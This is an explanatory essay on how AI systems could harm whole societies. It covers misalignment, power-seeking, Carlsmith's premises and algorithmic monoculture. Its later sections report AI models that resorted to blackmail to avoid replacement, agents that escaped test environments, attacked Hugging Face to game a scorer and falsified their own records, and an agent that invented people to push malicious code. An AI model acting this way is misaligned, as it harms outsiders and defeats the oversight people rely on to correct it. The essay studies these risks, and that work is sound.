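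Shah and colleagues group risks by the safeguards they call for. They call an AI system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and say it makes a mistake if it does not know the harm will follow. For example, an AI agent makes a mistake if it burns out a power line because nobody told it the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The team leaves mistakes and structural risks out of its plan because it expects ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes and regards structural risks as much harder for a developer to address. Most cases of overreliance, and many single points of failure, would be structural risks. A developer that followed this plan would therefore work on only one of the three drivers, and somebody else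 would have to take responsibility for overreliance and single points of failure.

Critch and Russell sort harms with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first is whether one unified group, such as a company, was mainly accountable for creating the technology. If not, the case is one of diffuse responsibility. If so, the remaining questions are whether the creators expected a major impact on society, expected a substantial risk, intended harm, and were acting for a state. The scheme covers every case, but Critch and Russell concede that this alone proves little, since sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case and would be useless. Their scheme is more helpful for deciding whom to hold responsible than for identifying what went wrong. Harm from a misaligned model could be classed as "worse than expected" or as wilful indifference, depending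 on what the model's creators knew.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a real precedent for diffuse responsibility. US share prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly wiping out about $1 trillion. Chin recounts that investigators found one very large sell order had set off a wave of selling by high-speed trading algorithms. The algorithms belonged to many companies, and no single company had built the system that failed. Because the losses were short-lived, the crash is better evidence that automated systems can interact dangerously than that such interactions lead to catastrophe.

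Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about a "production web" to show how a similar process could threaten everyone. Companies automate their managers, then the rest of their staff, because competitors that automate would otherwise undercut them. Automated mining, construction, freight and manufacturing companies begin trading mainly with each other, until they need nothing from people. By the time people realise that these companies are using up farmland and drinking water, society depends on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. No single company has to become dominant for this to happen. The story shows that misaligned aims and overreliance can operate together, though Critch and Russell don't estimate how likely it is.

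### What the three drivers leave out

The most important risk that the three drivers leave out is deliberate misuse. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. Hendrycks and colleagues use the attack to show that some people want mass death, and argue that AI could make such people far more capable. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, though someone would still have had to make the chemicals. None of the three drivers describes this danger, because the system did what the researchers asked and no essential service depended on it.

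The UK government paper discusses misuse, but its pathways include it only as one reason why a dominant company's model might fail. Elsewhere, the paper's summary warns of AI that is "misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled", although the matching sentence in the main text omits "misused". Helping malicious actors comes first in a separate list of eight future risks, and in one of the paper's scenarios for 2030, terrorists try to develop biological weapons with AI.

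This gap matters because work to reduce misalignment may make misuse worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that aligned AGI would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase it. A system that follows instructions more faithfully is more useful to malicious users as well as legitimate ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this conflict, but they regard good governance as essential. A law that dealt only with the three drivers could therefore reduce the risk from misalignment while increasing the risk from misuse.

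The three drivers also leave out some accidents. In one example from O'Connell and colleagues, an AI-controlled hacking attack accidentally destroys most networked infrastructure, even though the AI is neither misaligned nor out of control. AI's effect on other dangers is missing as well. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or people less able to respond, without being the catastrophe itself. They suggest that rivalry over AI could make war between major powers more likely, which could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. This requires no AI beyond what already exists. They present it as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much AI adds to the risk.

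### What a list of weapons misses

Misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance are different faults that need different fixes. Suppose an AI system balances a country's electricity supply. It may be misaligned, having learned to under-report shortages because its developers rewarded it for a clean record. That fault is in the system, and the developers need to retrain it. Or the system may work well but be a single point of failure, because it runs in every region and one bad update can black out the whole country. That fault is in how the grid company deployed the system, and a second supplier would help. Or the company may rely on the system so heavily that it has let go of every engineer who could run the grid by hand. That fault is in the institution, and better software would not fix it.

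A list of weapons would miss most of these harms. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says there is consensus on three kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour. A test for autonomous behaviour might catch the false reports, but a model could pass all the tests while running a grid that had no second supplier and no trained engineers. The list is still practical, because a developer can test a model for knowledge of nerve agents before releasing it, whereas nobody can test in advance how a thousand customers will come to depend on it.

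The officials' own wording separates system, deployment and institution less neatly than this. Their single-point-of-failure pathway includes an unsafe model and a competitive market as well as a risky deployment. Overreliance also makes a single point of failure much more dangerous, because it can leave a grid company without the trained engineers who could restore power while the software was down.

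### From a driver to a testable pathway

"Overreliance" on its own is too vague to test. Chin draws a flowchart from a risk's hazard to its event and consequence, showing where a safeguard could interrupt the chain. Two of the six worked examples come close to the three drivers, though Chin does not model the drivers themselves. In a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it makes biological weapons and drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The safeguards have to come before anyone builds the system. In a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, the event is that it displaces workers, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Most people want AI that can do useful work, so the safeguards have to come later, in how society uses it.

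Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- intent: whether anyone means to cause harm
- competency: whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- entity: whether people, AI systems or both cause the harm
- polarity: whether one agent is involved or several
- linearity: whether the steps form a simple chain or include feedback loops
- reach: whether the harm stays with those involved or spreads to others
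- order: whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect

These dimensions distinguish risks that a single label would group together. Sudden loss of control involves one agent and a simple causal chain, while gradual loss of control involves many agents and feedback loops, so a safeguard designed for one may not prevent the other. Some of the ratings are doubtful, though. Chin rates the reach of biological weapons as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved, yet most victims of a released virus would have had no part in making it. Reach matters most for distinguishing society-wide harm from ordinary harm, so this rating could mislead a regulator.

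The electricity example shows how the method could apply to the three drivers:

| Driver | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The system under-reports shortages | Demand exceeds supply and no alarm sounds | Engineers act too late to prevent a blackout | Simulate shortages and compare the system's reports with the true figures |
| Single point of failure | Every region uses the same system | One faulty update reaches them all | The whole country loses power at once | Simulate a shutdown and count the regions that keep power |
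| Overreliance | No engineer has run the grid by hand for years | The system fails and staff cannot take over | An outage of hours lasts for days | Hold a drill and time how long staff take to restore power |

Each test could show that a causal link is weaker than people feared. If a drill shows that engineers can restore power by hand within an hour, this overreliance pathway does not hold. Other pathways may remain, because a flowchart covers only one scenario. The tests also provide little evidence of how often the system will fail, and Chin does not assign probabilities to any of the pathways.

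The misalignment test is the least dependable of the three. According to the UK government paper, a model with situational awareness might behave differently in testing and in use, so accurate reports in a simulation would not prove that its reports from the real grid were accurate. Switching off a simulated grid doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same result whether or not the software can recognise a simulation.

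## How could a misaligned AI system harm a whole society?

A misaligned AI system can do a lot of harm without threatening humanity's future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of an AI system that runs the electricity grid for two towns. Its designers intend it to supply both, but during certain storms it sends power only to town A. Engineers can switch it off and supply town B themselves. They would have a much bigger problem if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted their attempts to remove it. Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, calls this misaligned power-seeking and thinks it is the kind of misalignment that creates the most existential risk.

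### How a system acquires the wrong aim

Here, an AI system has an aim if its actions steer towards the same result in many different situations, whether or not it has feelings or desires. Developers mostly shape these aims through training, adjusting the system many times so that it scores better on some measure of good behaviour. The measure may not match what they had in mind. In one of Carlsmith's examples, researchers trained an AI to complete a boat race by rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. In another, people rated an AI on how well it grasped an object, and it learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to be grasping.

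People respond to bad incentives in the same way. A railway builder paid by the mile has a reason to lay unnecessary track. Anyone watching the boat or the hand can spot the fault and change the reward, but faults are harder to spot and correct when a system does work that its raters can't follow. Raters may give high marks to behaviour they would reject if they understood it. More capable systems also find more ways to score well, including ones nobody thought to rule out. Developers can't simply remove this ability, because finding solutions that people would miss is much of what makes AI useful.

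An AI system can learn the wrong aim even when the reward is correct. Suppose developers reward an AI for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes has a green arrow beside it. The AI may learn to look for exits or to look for green arrows, and either aim earns the full reward in training. The two aims lead to different behaviour only in a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Carlsmith compares it to human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who want things like sex and status, and who now often pursue them while using contraception.

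Carlsmith suggests that a system might often learn a substitute aim instead of the intended one because the substitute may be simpler to learn, as avoiding pain is simpler than understanding genes, and may bring quicker feedback. Teaching the system what people really want does not solve the problem. For example, an AI trained to collect bananas among people might come to understand human wishes very well, and satisfy them whenever that earned it bananas, while still caring only about bananas.

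No one yet knows how often this happens. The comparison with evolution is weak evidence, as Carlsmith later acknowledged, because developers, unlike evolution, can try to avoid the problem. They can search for situations that expose a wrong aim, and researchers are working on ways to read a system's aims from its internal workings.

### Why many aims would favour power

A system that looks for green arrows and one that looks for a cure for cancer have different aims, but both will fail if someone switches them off, and both could do more with extra computers and money. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different aims lead to the same intermediate steps. Following Bostrom, Carlsmith lists five such steps, none of which requires a fear of death or a love of power: staying in operation, preventing changes to one's aims, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and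 acquiring resources.

In a small example, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team received a reward for touching the blocks and ramps, but both learned to take control of these objects because they were useful. The evidence is modest because the game was simple and nobody tried to discourage the behaviour.

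Carlsmith presents instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them. The claim can fail if, for example, a system's aim expires in an hour, because the system would gain little from building up resources. Training might also penalise visible power-seeking so consistently that a system never considers it. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but delicate, because the system would have to keep passing over plans it could recognise as effective.

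Some researchers, including Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide range of aims will seek power. Thorstad sets out five challenges to these proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also stress that the case for dangerous power-seeking depends on certain assumptions. If Thorstad is right, the claim that such agents will seek power has to rest on informal reasoning and on how AI systems behave.

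### Five links in the chain

A power-seeking system must still get past several obstacles before it can harm a whole society.

| Link | What has to happen | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The system has an unintended aim and tends to seek power to achieve it | Training that corrects the aim or confines it to short tasks |
| Capability | It can carry out plans that people struggle to counter | Specialised systems, such as one that is good at cancer research but poor at hacking and persuasion |
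| Access | It reaches something a society relies on, such as the payments network | Keeping it off that network, or requiring a person to approve each action |
| Failure of oversight | People do not notice what it is doing, or misread it | Monitoring while it runs, and checks by outsiders |
| Failure of correction | People cannot stop it and repair the damage, or choose not to | Practised shutdowns, backups, and a willingness to bear the cost of using them |

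Breaking any one link would prevent the harm, but the links are not independent, because a very capable system could weaken the ones that follow. For example, it wouldn't need to be given access to the payments network if it could hack in, and monitoring would catch less if it could deceive its supervisors.

Oversight is especially difficult if a system has long-term aims. Carlsmith points out that such a system may have reason to behave well long after its release, until it can seek power with little risk of being corrected. Years of good behaviour would then be weaker evidence of alignment than they appear. The system would need to know something about its own situation to follow this strategy, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as one of the argument's preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

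Competition can weaken several safeguards at once. Companies want AI that can run a factory for years, so they may reject systems that only handle short tasks. A safer system may also cost more or do less, which puts a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one. Even when everyone can see a problem, it may go uncorrected because nobody wants to be the first to switch off a profitable system.

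### Carlsmith's six premises

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
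| 2. There will be strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
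| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He had doubts about the second premise mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work. He found the third harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but thought it might be less difficult to build one that behaved well in the situations it actually met. For the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to give warning before the damage reached $1 trillion, which he compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas.

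For society-wide harm, the combined probability of Carlsmith's first four premises matters more than his final figure. Multiplying them gives about a 14 per cent chance of at least $1 trillion of damage, nearly three times the chance of existential catastrophe. This is only a rough guide, because Carlsmith counted the combined damage from all misaligned systems. A thousand separate incidents costing $1 billion each would meet his threshold, but courts and insurers might cope with them one at a time.

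Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. His result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent when he used low and high probabilities for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also described the product of the six probabilities as a lower bound, because AI could seek power and cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for this.

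In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. He announced only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about. Modest changes to the premises could produce a rise of about that size. For example, treating the first two as certain and keeping his other figures gives 9.9 per cent.

### Does multiplying the premises mislead?

The arithmetic is sound. The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A, and the same rule extends to six premises. The hard part is estimating the probability of B as if A had already happened.

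Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, there is a 90 per cent chance that AI systems will seek power and, if they do, a 90 per cent chance that they will defeat attempts to stop them. If it is easy, both chances are 10 per cent. The overall chance that AI systems will seek power and succeed is 41 per cent, the average of 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1). Averaging each step separately gives 50 per cent for both, and multiplying these gives 25 per cent, which is too low. If systems have started seeking power, alignment is probably hard, so their chance of defeating attempts to stop them is 82 per cent rather than 50 per cent.

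In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Carlsmith's estimate is far too low because multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a risk look small. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. Six such steps give about 1.6 per cent and three give 12.5 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how many steps the writer chooses. Soares also notes that survival might require several things to go right. As an illustration, he gives a 50 per cent chance of having at least 20 years to prepare, 75 per cent that alignment is fairly easy, and 60 per cent that researchers are careful and competent. If humanity needs all three, its chance of survival is only 22.5 per cent.

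Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many steps. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a very low probability. He also doubted that humanity needs all three of Soares's conditions, since people might survive with less time or a less competent research community. Dependence between steps can lower a probability as well as raise it. For example, $1 trillion of damage might frighten governments into acting, which would make the next premise less likely.

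The figures suggest that Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about how likely the premises are, rather than about the method. Carlsmith also made a three-premise version of the argument, covering whether people can build the systems, whether alignment is much harder than misalignment, and whether the result is catastrophe. He gave 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again comes to about 5 per cent. Soares gave 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which comes to 77 per cent. When Soares used all six premises, his answer fell to 69 per cent, so doubling the number of steps explains only a small part of the gap. The larger part comes from the last two premises, whose combined probability is 7 per cent for Carlsmith and 90 per cent for Soares.

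### What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026

Since Carlsmith wrote, researchers have been able to observe AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Some models from every developer chose blackmail or another harmful act when they had few other ways to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Instructions not to do so reduced this behaviour but did not end it. Anthropic knew of no such case in actual use.

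A real intrusion followed in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models gained internet access they were not supposed to have and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible.

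The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research. They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board.

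Errors in the benchmark gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked. The agents had assumed that it would check how they obtained their answers, and they spent much of their effort trying to get past that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put it in place.

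This looks like the boat race on a much larger scale, with agents pursuing a passing score instead of the skill the score was meant to measure. Nobody has yet shown that a faulty reward in training was the cause. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. The evidence on motive is also limited, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. Some agents had also found ways to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications.

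Later the same month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

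In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, but it would not necessarily do so at the same rate elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one long sequence and later agents reused accounts and material left by an earlier one.

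Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The comparison fits both incidents because the agents were trying to do what people had asked, but in ways those people would never have allowed.

### How far the evidence goes

Critics can reasonably object that these tests were contrived. Anthropic's researchers wrote a story that left their models few harmless options, and a model trained on fiction might have continued the plot. Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested, chose blackmail far more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This counts against that explanation but does not rule it out. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence because the targets were real and nobody had designed the tests to provoke an attack. But they happened under unusual conditions,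 with reduced safeguards and some tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. AISI can't say when its agents understood that their actions were real, and sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

Impossible tasks also come up outside laboratories. An office worker might easily ask an agent to retrieve a file that no longer exists. And in some of AISI's runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to finish the task properly.

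A different objection comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argue that humans seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI does not share. Carlsmith answers that his argument does not depend on any such instinct. Power is useful for most purposes, and people seek more of it when it is easy to get. Most people would not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but nearly all would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque.

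The Hugging Face attack supports part of each side's case. The agents acquired access, information and allies because these helped them towards a passing score, without any apparent instinct for power. But some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. The narrow aim of passing a test also gives an agent little reason to hold on to power after the test ends. The attack is good evidence that agents will take unauthorised steps to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they would try to control a society.

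Others are hopeful because people would have many chances to intervene. For example, AISI's security team ended every run within an hour of the alarm, and the volunteer rejected the malicious code.

OpenAI missed its own chances to intervene, though. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the attack. That may be true, but confirming OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of METR's investigation, and those safeguards do not protect anyone from a model that is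 still in the laboratory.

Soares and Carlsmith had already disagreed about whether people would learn from such warnings. Soares predicted that they would not, and pointed out that governments had not even banned research on making viruses more dangerous, which has far weaker commercial support than AI. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but noted how strongly people had reacted to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. The record so far is mixed. OpenAI failed to act on its early warnings, but AISI stopped its tests at once and is tightening its controls on internet access.

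Both incidents fell far short of society-wide harm. They affected outsiders who had no part in the tests, but the victims were identifiable and no essential service stopped. Three of the five links in the chain were present: the agents showed an unwanted disposition and considerable capability, and oversight failed for a time. But the agents did not reach anything that a whole society relies on, and people were able to stop them. They were even further from meeting the UK officials' conditions for an existential threat, which include control over critical systems and the ability to prevent a shutdown. AISI nevertheless warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

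## How does dependence on a few AI systems create single points of failure?

An AI system can harm a whole society without being misaligned. It can do what people want for years and then stop working, and if enough of a country depends on it, much of the country's activity will stop too. It can also keep running but give thousands of organisations the same wrong answer.

### Shared providers, shared models and shared mistakes

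Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to look for tumours on scans. If they all run it in one company's data centre, a power failure there would leave all 100 without it. A second data centre in another city would solve this problem.

The hospitals might instead buy from ten software companies that use ten different data centres but build their products on the same model. A faulty update to that model would reach every hospital. Spare data centres would not help, because they would run the same faulty model.

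Even unrelated models from different developers may make the same mistakes. Models used in different hospitals might all miss the same rare tumour, perhaps because they were trained on similar scans. The models would still appear to work normally, so nobody would have a reason to investigate, and a doctor who asked another model for a second opinion would get the same wrong answer.

Algorithmic monoculture is the use of the same model, or very similar ones, by many separate decision-makers. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. In its summary *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists reliance on a few dominant providers separately from the widespread use of similar models and training data.

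### Why correlation matters

If each of N systems fails on a given day with probability p, the expected number of failures that day is Np, whether or not the systems have anything in common. But what they have in common affects how likely they are to fail on the same day.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation between two systems' failures, written ρ. It is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the systems always fail together. Each system contributes p(1−p) to the variance of the total, which measures how far the number of failures tends to stray from its average. Each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of systems contributes a further ρp(1−p). Adding these gives:

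Variance = Np(1−p) + N(N−1)ρp(1−p) = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

If each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of a failure each day, the average is always one failure a day. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures the typical distance from that average.

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard deviation | Chance that all 100 fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1 | 1 in 10^200 |
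| 0.1 | About 3.3 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | About 10 | 1 in 100 |

When the failures are independent, the chance of even ten on the same day is one in 13 million. When the correlation is 1, every hospital loses its system on one day in 100, and nothing goes wrong on the other 99. A manager who looked only at the average, or at one hospital's record, could not tell these situations apart.

The middle row assumes that on one day in ten the hospitals either all work or all fail, and that on other days they fail independently. If failures instead came in small clusters with the same overall correlation of 0.1, all 100 hospitals might almost never fail together. To judge the danger, people therefore need to know what the systems have in common as well as how often they have failed together.

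A backup is also less useful when its failures are correlated with those of the main system. If each system fails on a given day with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail on the same day with probability p² + ρp(1−p). Two systems that each fail one day in 100 would both fail on about one day in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but on about 11 days in 10,000 with a correlation of only 0.1.

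### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why organisations may choose the same algorithms as each other even if this is dangerous, and why such monoculture can do harm without any system failing.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or use a commercial algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm and it has undervalued a good candidate, both may overlook that person. If the firm that chooses second uses its own evaluators instead, it has another chance to notice them.

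The result holds under two conditions. When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. Then, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it.

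The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm does better with its own evaluators, since it gains independence and loses no accuracy. If the algorithm keeps improving, the firm will eventually prefer it, so at some level of accuracy in between, the firm must do equally well with either. At that level, a firm that uses humans would do better if its rival used humans too, so both firms would gain by giving up the algorithm together. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm will strictly prefer it whatever the other does, even though both would still be better off if they both used humans.

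This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic planning, in which a new road can make everyone's journey longer because each driver has a reason to take it. A monoculture can form without any firm being careless, because each firm chooses the most accurate tool available and ignores how using the same tool as other firms harms them.

The losses in the worked examples are small. With three candidates and one common assumption about ranking errors, the firms' hires are worth about 4 per cent less than if both firms had used humans. With three firms and four candidates, the loss is below 0.2 per cent. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, and under one standard model of ranking errors monoculture makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a different hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall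 welfare there. These results give no reason to expect a catastrophe from ordinary use, but they undermine the assumption that a tool that is better for each user must be better for all users together. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that a small, steady loss may be hard to notice.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A country with dozens of competing AI models might seem safe from monoculture. To test this, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models, using three sets of data:

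- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard
- ratings by 20 models of 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, 450 of which the team also rated by hand

Good models often agree simply because they are often right. To exclude this kind of agreement, the team looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models tested agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random guesses.

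As one would expect, models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more errors in common. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has publicly described a link between them. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues independently found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

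The 60 per cent figure measures whether two models that have both failed do so in the same way, whereas ρ in the formula above measures whether they fail on the same occasions. Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two students who had never met might both choose the same wrong answer to a trick question. The newest models in the hiring tests dated from 2024. If the trend with accuracy has continued, today's models may share even more mistakes, but these data cannot confirm that.

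Shared mistakes matter most when people use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. A bank that buys a second model to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects, particularly if both come from the same company.

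The team also simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random and independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job description, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75 per cent would have got none. Some of those rejections may be fair, since a weak applicant may deserve to be rejected by every firm.

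Diversity did not always produce better results. In a fuller simulation, 15 firms could each hire one of 30 applicants, whom the team had also rated by hand. Among the language-model scenarios, the firms did worst when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest models from different companies, which shared more errors than a random selection of models but were individually more accurate. An organisation that replaces a good model with a poor one just to be different may therefore make worse decisions. In a larger market, with 60 applicants and 30 firms, applicants who found a job were more likely to get a firm they liked when every firm used the same model, because several firms wanted the same people.

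### Failures so far

The clearest precedent for a single point of failure in widely used software comes from security software rather than AI. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations, so airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

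CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many of the computers could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time. Recovery took days. A supplier can therefore correct its mistake far sooner than its customers can recover from it.

Three cloud outages followed in the autumn of 2025. On 20 October, an automated system at Amazon Web Services wiped the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Other Amazon services depended on that database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. On 29 October, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's Azure cloud for more than eight hours. On 18 November, a file that helps detect automated visitors grew too large and crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites. The outage disrupted ChatGPT and many other services.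 Most traffic was flowing again in about three hours, and Cloudflare had restored everything within six.

These were failures of shared providers that engineers could repair. A government order can also make AI models unavailable when there is no technical fault. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users worldwide. The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards.

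Access returned in stages. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations regained access to Mythos 5 a few days before the controls ended, under a permission for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Other organisations' access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks with the government.

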